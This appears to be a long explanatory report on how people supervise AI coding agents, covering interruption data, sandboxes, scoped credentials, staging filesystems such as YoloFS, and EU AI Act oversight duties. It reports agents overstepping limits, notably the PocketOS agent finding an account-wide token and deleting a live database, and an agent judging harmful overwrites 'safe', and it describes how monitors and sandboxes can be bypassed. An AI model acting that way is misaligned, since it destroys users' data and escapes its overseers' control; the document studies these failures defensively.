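Anthropic's February study shows that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full auto-approval more often and also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

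Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
| :- | -: |
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents but have changed how they do it. They stop approving each action, let the agent work, and step in when something needs attention, which the company takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

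The listed reasons for interrupting give this some support, since a user generally has to have read something the agent wrote to supply a missing fact or correct a mistake. But a user can tell that an agent is stuck without following its work, and a user who stops it because they already have what they need is not catching an error. None of the reasons is specifically to prevent harm, though some corrections may have prevented it.

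The rise from 5% to 9% has other possible explanations, and Anthropic acknowledges two. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and Claude Code's default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action. New users could refuse a command at the prompt, so some of their objections would not have counted as interruptions. The rate is also measured per turn. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn contains more opportunities to interrupt, so the rate could rise even if people paid no more attention per minute.

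The number of interventions is an unreliable measure of how closely people watch an agent. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The obvious explanation is that the agent needed less help, so the drop does not prove that staff had stopped watching. An increase in users' interruptions could likewise have causes other than closer attention.

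The company jellyfishresearch looked more directly at long turns in its own data and found little supervision in more than 80% of them. This casts doubt on the idea that people who let agents run are watching closely, and it agrees with the earlier interviews, in which developers rarely followed an agent's work live. Little supervision is still compatible with interruptions if people mostly leave the agent alone, check on it occasionally, and interrupt when they dislike what they find.

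That is a reasonable way to steer a project, but it is much less useful against a deletion that lasts 103 seconds. Anthropic did not report how long problems had been developing before people interrupted, so we cannot judge whether they did so in time. The pattern may also have changed since auto mode became the default, because most new users no longer start with an approval prompt for each action.

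### Supervising several sessions at once

Many developers run more than one agent, which lengthens the time to notice. Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for the number that one person can manage, called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich helped to develop it in the early 2000s:

```
fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1
```

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up. The "+ 1" is for the robot the operator is dealing with at that moment.

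Suppose an agent can work usefully for 12 minutes, and the supervisor then needs 3 minutes to review the result and give the next instruction. Fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. The supervisor spends minutes 0 to 3 on the first session, 3 to 6 on the second, and so on, finishing with the fifth at minute 15. By then the first session has been working alone for 12 minutes and is ready for review.

Real sessions are less orderly than the formula assumes. It treats all agents as having similar, predictable neglect times, with no two needing help at once and a supervisor who can switch between projects without losing time. If the supervisor needs one extra minute to remember what each session was doing, interaction time becomes four minutes and fan-out drops to four. Later researchers added waiting time to the formula because a robot that stops while the operator is busy has to wait for help.

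A more serious problem is that fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep productive, not how many they can stop in time. In the five-session example, each session runs unwatched for 12 of every 15 minutes. A 103-second deletion that started at a random moment in one of them would have about a 69% chance of beginning and ending while the supervisor was busy with the other four. Even with two sessions and equal attention to each, the supervisor would be looking at the wrong one half the time.

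Neglect time is also hard to estimate for an agent. A robot that strays off course usually gets worse gradually, but an agent can do good work for an hour and then delete a database in one call. An average from the good hour doesn't predict when the agent will make that call. Someone who runs several agents should therefore rely on automatic limits and use the fan-out figure only as a guide to workload.

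### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also interrupt itself. If it stops to ask before a doubtful action, the supervisor does not have to spot the problem, and the action does no harm before the supervisor answers. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

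In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%). Some of these stops are ordinary conversation, so counting them all overstates how often Claude held back from something risky. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

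PocketOS is an example of the second fault. Its agent had a credentials problem, which is a common reason for Claude to ask for help, but it went looking for a token instead. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it said it should have asked first. An agent will not stop to ask about an action it does not see as doubtful, so its silence does not mean the work is safe.

Other software can force a pause without relying on the agent to flag its own uncertainty. Cursor offers a mode in which a classifier reviews actions that its fixed rules and sandbox do not settle. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can usually find another way to continue. By the company's figures, only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user, which is few enough for people to read each question properly. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes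 OpenAI's similar approach to very long tasks, in which a monitor can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue.

A pause is useful only if the software waits for a real answer. In an overnight run, a question at one in the morning may hold up the work until eight, and a user who returns to find nothing done will be tempted to turn the questions off. It is better for the agent to set the doubtful step aside and continue with work that does not depend on it. The question then delays less work, and the user has less reason to turn questions off.

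## Limiting and undoing what an agent can do

The build script in the earlier example edits the shell's configuration file too quickly for anyone to stop it by hand. A limit set beforehand can block the edit, and restoring a saved copy can undo it afterwards, so neither depends on someone noticing in time. But a limit can also block work that the supervisor wanted, and someone still has to decide whether to keep a reversible change.

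### Sandboxes and rules on file paths

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, however the command is written. On Linux, a program called Bubblewrap starts a command with only chosen folders visible or writable. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process permanently give up access to files. macOS has a similar facility called Seatbelt. The restrictions also apply to every program the command starts, so they cover Cargo and the build script as well as the shell.

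Products vary widely in how much they use these tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found that as of July 2026 the most work had gone into Codex's sandboxing. Claude Code's sandbox was optional, and OpenCode had no sandbox and relied on permission rules.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. They can read most other files but need approval to contact a new internet domain. The build script could therefore read the developer's SSH key, but it could not send the key to an unapproved server or change the shell's configuration file. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because a program can send out the files it reads if its network access is unrestricted,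 and can escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access is.

Claude Code's own file tools, hooks and locally added tools run outside its sandbox, which does not work on native Windows. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has configured it to exit instead.

The sandbox can also block legitimate work. Cargo keeps downloaded packages in the home folder, so a first build may fail until the developer makes that folder writable. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user has to approve the retry, and in auto mode the classifier decides. But a rule that always allows `cargo build` also approves the retry, so the build script runs with full access and no prompt. Users can turn these retries off. A sandbox that was too strict or too loose for the task was a factor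 in 41 of the 290 reports of file misuse. Zhong and colleagues note that repeated requests to leave the sandbox lead people to disable it.

Rules on file paths can give an agent different access to different folders. A Claude Code user can allow writing to one extra folder, or block commands from reading the home folder while leaving the project readable. Codex keeps the project's `.git` folder read-only, which protects the version history but means that the agent needs extra access to make a commit. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. That would stop a clean-up command from removing files, although the agent could presumably still overwrite their contents.

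A stronger boundary around an agent can also make it harder to observe. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### Narrow credentials

A sandbox that allows connections to a service usually can't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Whether the service accepts a request depends largely on the credential sent with it. A credential with narrow permissions therefore limits what the agent can do with a service that the sandbox has to let it reach.

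Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS deletion, issues tokens for a whole account, a workspace, a project, or one environment within a project. The agent had found a token for the whole account. Abdelwahab says that the right scope existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the testing environment should have prevented the agent from deleting the live volume.

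Some systems keep the real credential out of the agent's reach. In Claude Code on the web, the agent's Git program holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a program that relays its requests. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. Even a command that printed every secret in the sandbox would not reveal the real token. Cowork gives each session its own token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

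Narrow credentials take time to set up, and they fail when a task needs more access than anyone expected. People usually widen them in response. Wang and colleagues found limits on scope in 16 of the 21 systems they examined, but observed that "always allow" choices keep widening those limits and that no system had a principled way to narrow them again. Short-lived tokens help because someone has to renew the access.

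### How YoloFS stages a change

Staging lets the agent make changes but keeps them separate from the real files until a person accepts them. YoloFS, an experimental filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, does this for the whole disk. (In "YOLO mode", an agent runs without asking for approval.) YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary filesystem, so any program those commands start also has to go through it.

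YoloFS has three main parts. A store holds the contents of new and changed files. A map records where the current version of each changed path is: in the store, elsewhere on the disk if the agent renamed a file, or nowhere if the agent deleted it. A journal lists every change to the map in order, so it covers less than the session journals described earlier.

Suppose the agent runs `cargo build` under YoloFS and, as in the researchers' original example, the build script tries to read the SSH key and edit the shell's configuration file.

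1. A hook passes the command to YoloFS, which runs it without a permission prompt.
2. Cargo writes its compiled files to the project folder. YoloFS puts them in the store and adds them to the journal.
3. The script tries to read the SSH key. By default, YoloFS asks before a command opens files in the home folder outside the project. It holds the read and shows the supervisor the path, the operation and the name of the process. The supervisor refuses.
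4. The script opens the shell's configuration file to add its line, and YoloFS asks again. Suppose the supervisor allows this, since installers often make such edits. YoloFS copies the file into the store, and the script changes only the copy.
5. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent the changed files and the refused read.
6. The agent either continues or returns to the snapshot before the build.
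7. At the end of the session, the supervisor reviews the net changes and accepts them, discards them or leaves them staged.

A simplified journal for the build might contain:

```
S  /home/user/my-project/target/debug/app  1      none
G  /home/user/.ssh/id_rsa                  read   user-denied
G  /home/user/.bashrc                      write  user-allowed
S  /home/user/.bashrc                      2      /home/user/.bashrc
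P  after-build
```

An S line records a staged file, with its number in the store and the location of the previous version. A G line records a decision about access, and a P line marks a snapshot. Because each S line points to the previous version, YoloFS can work out what one command changed without replaying the whole session.

The real configuration file stays unchanged until the supervisor accepts the session, so if the developer opens a new terminal before then, the added line does not run. The disadvantage is that YoloFS also hides the agent's useful work from programs outside it, so the developer's editor might still show the old source code.

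YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal, without copying the disk. The next time a command changes a staged file, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. Returning to an earlier snapshot adds another marker and erases nothing, so the supervisor can still inspect the changes the agent abandoned, and the agent can restore them if returning was a mistake.

Only the user can accept changes or answer questions about access. Zhong and colleagues describe accepting and discarding as decisions about the whole session, so a supervisor who wants to keep the corrected source code but not the edit to the configuration file would have to undo that edit first.

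YoloFS asks the user about reads because staging cannot reverse them. For each path, the user can have YoloFS allow access, ask every time, ask only before writes, allow only reads, or refuse everything. A rule for a folder also covers its contents unless a more specific rule applies. For example, YoloFS would ask about Cargo's package folder on the first build, and one saved rule would cover later sessions. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

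### Tests of YoloFS

In the hidden-damage tests described earlier, Claude Code with YoloFS corrected the damage in eight of 11 projects. It accepted the changes in the other three, but they remained staged, so a supervisor could still have rejected them. In one of those three, a setup script had overwritten the project's configuration and secret settings with production defaults, and the agent judged the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation". No person reviewed the changes in these tests, so we do not know how often a supervisor would have caught them.

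The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. They counted an interaction whenever the user had to act before the agent could continue.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Interactions per task |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

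YoloFS needed fewer user interactions than plain Claude Code, mostly because it needed none for work inside the project, where Claude Code averaged 0.8 per task. For files outside the project, YoloFS averaged 0.9 and Claude Code 1.1. Codex prompted users as rarely as YoloFS did, but it averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.1 for YoloFS, because it ran each command in its sandbox first and often had to run it again outside.

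The program running the tests always chose "allow", so the results measure how many questions people would face, not how well they would answer them. Claude Code also asked about most shell commands in these tests. It would ask less often in auto mode, now the default, so YoloFS's advantage on this measure would probably shrink. YoloFS's ability to undo changes would still matter, because auto mode's classifier can allow a harmful command.

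YoloFS added little delay in a workload based on real changes to the Linux kernel. It ran as fast as the ordinary filesystem until the end, when accepting more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

### Comparison with Git and containers

Git can also show and reverse changes, but only to the project files it tracks. An agent can also damage the Git history, as happened in the September deletion. Extending Git to the whole disk would mean scanning, hashing and copying a huge number of files. Git examines files only when someone runs it, so it cannot pause an agent's attempt to read the SSH key while the supervisor decides whether to allow it.

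Claude Code's own file copies are quicker to use but even less complete, because they omit changes made by shell commands. Anthropic says Claude Code creates a checkpoint for each user prompt, not each command, and keeps file copies for only the latest 100 checkpoints.

A container can limit network access and running programs as well as files, but it adapts less easily. Docker and Bubblewrap set which folders a command can see when they start it, so adding a folder requires restarting the command. Landlock can tighten the limits on a running process but cannot relax them. None of the three can pause an unexpected access attempt until a person approves or denies it. A container also cannot undo changes to real folders shared with it, so if the developer shares the project folder with write access, deleting a project file inside the container deletes the real file.

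OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem often used with containers, can stage changes in a separate layer. A single layer combines the effects of every command, so undoing commands individually requires a new layer for each. In researchers' tests, OverlayFS failed after about 50 snapshots. *Sandlock* (2026) describes another approach, a sandbox that combines network limits with reversible file changes and needs no administrator rights.

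YoloFS has been used much less than Git or Docker. It runs on two versions of the Linux kernel and covers only files, so the developer still needs a sandbox to limit network access. Anthropic reports that standard isolation tools worked in its products while the custom parts around them failed, which is a good reason not to rely on a new filesystem as the only protection.

### Safeguards at the target

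A filesystem on the developer's machine cannot restore a database that another company hosts. The developer can recover the old data only if that company kept it or the developer has a copy elsewhere.

Railway allows a deletion but delays its effect by 48 hours, which blocks very little work. However, data that someone urgently wants gone remains for two more days. The delay can also be too short, because a deletion made late on a Friday becomes final late on Sunday, before many people are back at work.

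A delay on deletions does not help if an agent overwrites the data, as in the case denseflux reported. Recovery then requires an older copy that the same mistake could not affect. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying backup deletions too. In a thread on its forum, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway says it is also separating backups from volumes. A user in the thread warns that deleting a project also deletes any backup stored inside it. A supervisor should therefore keep at least one copy in a different account, with a credential the agent does not have. Even then, a daily backup can be missing up to a day's changes.

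Railway's website also has a form of staging, which collects changes to a project's services and settings in a list and applies none of them until the user deploys them. The PocketOS agent bypassed these protections by sending its request through an older interface, so a service has to apply its safeguards to every route that can delete data.

### Effects that cannot be undone

*Atomix* (2026) describes a system that delays agents' actions until they are safe to finalise. In its example, an agent booking a trip can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel room for a fee, but it cannot unsend the confirmation email. Cancelling the room is a compensating action, which offsets the booking without restoring the exact situation before it.

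Replacing a disclosed SSH key only partly compensates for the disclosure, because a stranger may already have used the old key to read data. The supervisor can correct a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have acted on it. Whether the supervisor can reverse a change on an outside service depends on what data the service keeps and what actions it permits. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that the ability to roll back was the rarest capability it examined, and the ability to undo outside effects was even rarer.

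Only an estimated 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, so holding them for a separate check is practical. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes local files in a temporary copy and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks the whole sequence of actions before releasing anything. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they could send out the key.

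Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that broke a policy when run normally. Cordon stopped all 45 before they had any lasting effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers chose tasks with this kind of risk, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. An outbox suits a message better than a request whose answer the agent needs for its next step. For example, if the agent has to create an account and then use the account number, holding the request stops the work. Once Cordon releases a message or request, it can only help people trace the effects or compensate for them.

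Sometimes an agent does not know whether an outside action happened. For example, a server may charge a customer but lose its connection before confirming the payment. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault in 12 business tasks with two small open models. Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5% of runs. When the researchers repeated those successful runs with the fault, the agents recovered correctly in only 46.7%. Simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53.3% of all trials that used that method.

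A service can prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. The three services in the test that supported these keys produced no duplicates when the agents used them. But the agent could not create this protection itself. In five tasks where the service lacked it, retrying repeated the action in all 400 trials. Tests with newer commercial models also showed a gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults. A supervisor who interrupts an agent during a payment likewise may not know whether the payment went through, and should check the account before letting the agent try again.

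### The cost of tight limits

An agent is useful because it can do what its user can do, so all these limits may make it less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by giving 12 coding agents 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction, with three attempts at each. At the first level, the agents had full administrative rights. At the second, they worked as an ordinary user. At the third, they could also write to only a few folders and contact only 205 approved domains, plus the provider of their own model.

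Every agent did worse under the strictest policy, but the cost took different forms. Grok 4.5 lost the least success, 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points while its cost rose by 21.4%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited. The results for the other 82 were:

| Outcome | Full rights | Ordinary user | Strictest policy |
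| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss came from removing administrative rights, which an agent on a developer's machine normally lacks. Adding the file, network and remaining privilege limits added only another 1.8 points to the loss. But this comparison excludes the seven impossible tasks, and agents that still succeeded often took longer and needed more model output. In one pair of tasks that the researchers examined closely, nearly all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source because the agent could not install it.

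The losses also came mostly from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the strictest policy. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, compared with a drop from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. A team can therefore estimate the effect of proposed limits beforehand by running its usual builds and tests under them. The agents in the study received no explanation of the limits and encountered them only as errors. Telling an agent which folders and domains it can use might avoid some of the wasted attempts, though the study did not test this.

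The main argument for limits is that they can let an agent do more without interruption. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. YoloFS goes further inside the project because it can allow a destructive command and still restore the files. For most development work, this approach seems better than either unrestricted access or a prompt for every command. The strictest limits can then apply to secrets, live systems and outgoing messages, where mistakes are difficult or impossible to undo.

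But staging mostly postpones the supervisor's work. Someone still has to review the changes before accepting them, and a large build can create thousands of files. A tired supervisor may approve that list as carelessly as a permission prompt. Putting changes to files outside the project at the top of the list would help, because there are usually few of them and they would include the edit to the shell's configuration file.

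## Legal duties to keep records and provide human oversight

Keeping a session journal or reviewing an agent's work is mostly voluntary today. In the European Union, the AI Act will require logs and human oversight for some AI systems from December 2027. In the United States, six AI companies have signed a voluntary accord on safety controls.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which either do sensitive work, such as sorting job applications, or form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Someone who uses an agent only for a private hobby doesn't count as a deployer.

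*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system is becoming dangerous or has changed substantially, and help the deployer monitor it. The Act lists specific events only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified each match. For other systems, the article does not expressly require a record of who approved an action, and the approver's identity is also the weakest field in the proposed journal formats.

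Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The period can be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon for a company that used it in a high-risk system and had no other logs. The duty covers logs that the system generates automatically, so it probably doesn't cover terminal recordings a developer makes with their own wrapper.

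The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight duty. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either by building in the means or by telling the deployer what to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
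- remain aware that people tend to rely too heavily on such systems (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

Stopping a terminal agent safely and reversing its output are both difficult. A stop key alone would not always bring the system to a safe state, and reversing the output may require staging or a separate backup.

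Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use is creating a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Appointing a junior developer with no power to stop the agent would not meet these duties.

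### Application dates

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many older compliance guides still give the original date.

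Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. No system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, according to a Council of the EU working document on the proposal.

A high-risk system placed on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption may be short-lived for terminal agents, because their makers often change the model, the permission rules or the sandbox. The Act does not specify which of these changes would count as significant.

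### When a terminal agent would be high-risk

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents and covers them under its general definitions. The high-risk duties apply only to an agent that meets the ordinary tests, which depend mainly on the provider's intended purpose for the system, not on how much access it has. An agent that fixes a build with full access to a developer's home folder would normally fall outside those duties, even though it could delete everything in the folder.

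The table applies the tests to some jobs that a terminal agent could do.

| Intended use | Probable classification |
| :- | :- |
| Fixing builds or writing an ordinary business application | Not high-risk |
| Writing code for a credit-scoring product | The product is high-risk, but the coding agent probably isn't |
| Running scripts that rank job applicants | High-risk |
| Working as a safety component in the operation of an electricity grid | High-risk |
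| Reading session journals to rate developers' performance | High-risk |

The Act has exceptions for some limited tasks within the Annex III areas, so a real case would need closer examination. Adding a permission prompt would not be enough to avoid the rules, because human involvement does not change a system's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) that an agent supplying data to a decision-making system can count as part of that system. A terminal agent that only collects and tidies job applications could therefore become part of a high-risk hiring system.

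The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also create some doubt about whether general-purpose agents are high-risk. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the draft treats the provider as intending those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Anthropic describes Claude Code as able to do anything a person can do from the command line. Read literally, the draft could make an agent sold that way high-risk, even for customers who only want it to fix their builds.

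That seems broader than the Act's purpose, since the Commission also says that most AI systems pose little or no risk. The guidelines are a May 2026 draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers will probably respond by ruling out high-risk uses more clearly in their documentation.

A customer that takes a system sold for ordinary purposes and changes its intended purpose to a high-risk one can take on the provider's duties. If it used a coding agent to rank job applicants, for example, it might have to ensure that a harness written by someone else produced adequate logs and could stop safely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that existing law already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that applying it to them needs separate analysis. That analysis is needed, for instance,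 to decide how duties are divided between the maker of a harness and the company that repurposes it.

### Technical standards

The Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, and companies that follow these technical rules are presumed to comply. The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those requested for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covered quality management.

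Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that a European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. The logging draft covers how to select the events to record and which of them deployers need for monitoring, according to the German engineering association VDE. DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, lists a companion draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, as open for comment until 7 October 2026. Companies therefore have little more than drafts to use in deciding whether a transcript is an adequate log or whether they also need a record of what each command changed.

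Two international standards were further along in June 2026. ISO, the international standards organisation, listed ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left. That month, it listed ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight, as under publication in one copy of its entry and as a final draft awaiting approval in another. Both standards apply to AI systems in general, and neither is compulsory in itself.

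In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the agency's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents, authorise them and log what they do. The paper is a request for comments and sets no requirements. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is voluntary.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator,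 and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

On 3 December, the companies and the administration set dates for these steps. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

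The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both pass audits that checked quite different things.

The accord's commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, do not mention session records or how long to keep them. They do require monitoring during deployment, and controls to prevent models from getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". An auditor would probably need to examine some session records to judge whether those controls work, but that would be arranged between the auditor and the AI company. The accord would not give a business that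 uses Codex any new duty to keep its own transcripts or any new right to see OpenAI's.

### Whether the duties provide control

Logging provides evidence of what an agent did but does not by itself control the agent. In the build-command example, keeping the logs for six months would at least give someone time to discover the edit to the shell's configuration file and trace it to the build.

The oversight duties go further than the record-keeping duties because they include the power to stop the system and to override or reverse its output. But Article 14 mainly requires the provider to make oversight possible. A company could have a stop button and a trained supervisor and still lose its files in a deletion like the 103-second one described earlier.

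*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a trade-off for regulators: a checklist takes little work, but oversight that doesn't work may pass it, while an experiment that measures how well people oversee a system takes a lot of work and applies only to one setting. For permission prompts, a checklist would cover whether the harness shows a prompt and whether the supervisor can refuse. Oversight can meet both requirements and still be ineffective, as in Anthropic's study, where testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A regulator that wanted evidence of control would have to require a test of that kind, preferably with people working on their own projects.

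Paperwork can improve control if it settles who does what. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against offering an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and specifying what they can decide, when they must intervene and whom they should contact. Such a document might have shortened OpenAI's September 2026 incident, in which confusion over who or what should stop the run delayed the halt.

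A record can also serve as a control if a later step depends on it. Kainan and Hershman propose a gate that blocks a commit from being deployed if its session record is missing or fails a policy check. This would keep unreviewed code out of a live product, but it would come too late to prevent the edit to the developer's own configuration file.

### Ben Green: oversight that people cannot provide

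In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The policies assumed that people could spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people generally can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse.

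Green argues that such policies can therefore be worse than useless. The promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts a system it would otherwise have rejected. Both the agency and the vendor can then blame the overseer when the system fails. He wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public should then be able to review and approve this evidence.

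The evidence on permission prompts supports his first claim. One reply is that the AI Act doesn't rely solely on the overseer. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, are applied. The Act also explicitly mentions automation bias, but this is a weak reply because the research on complacency reviewed earlier found that training and instructions did not prevent such errors.

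A better reply is that Green's evidence comes mostly from people judging predictions, while supervisors of terminal agents can do more than judge. Someone guessing whether a defendant will reoffend cannot check the answer at the time. A developer can run the program, compare files, restrict a token or restore a backup, and none of these depends on catching a bad command in a stream of good ones. Green's argument is therefore strong against a rule that a person must approve every action, but much weaker against a duty to make actions reversible.

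Someone still has to decide what the agent is for and when to turn it off, so the argument does not justify removing people altogether. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is sensible, and a team can apply it on a small scale by planting a few harmful commands in a test project and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### Madeleine Elish: blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how a human overseer can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She names this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

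One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many early accounts blamed the operators. They were in a similar position to a supervisor who sees `cargo build` succeed but has no record of what the build script wrote.

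A session journal can make this problem worse. In the example journal, the approval of `cargo build` and the write to the shell's configuration file appear six seconds apart, which makes it look as though the developer approved the write. A fairer record would also show what the prompt displayed. A terminal recording does, although it would also show that the developer answered in two seconds.

Supervisors are sometimes at fault, however, and the blame can be hard to divide. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road. US investigators named her inattention as the immediate cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but people are bad at long, uneventful watches like hers.

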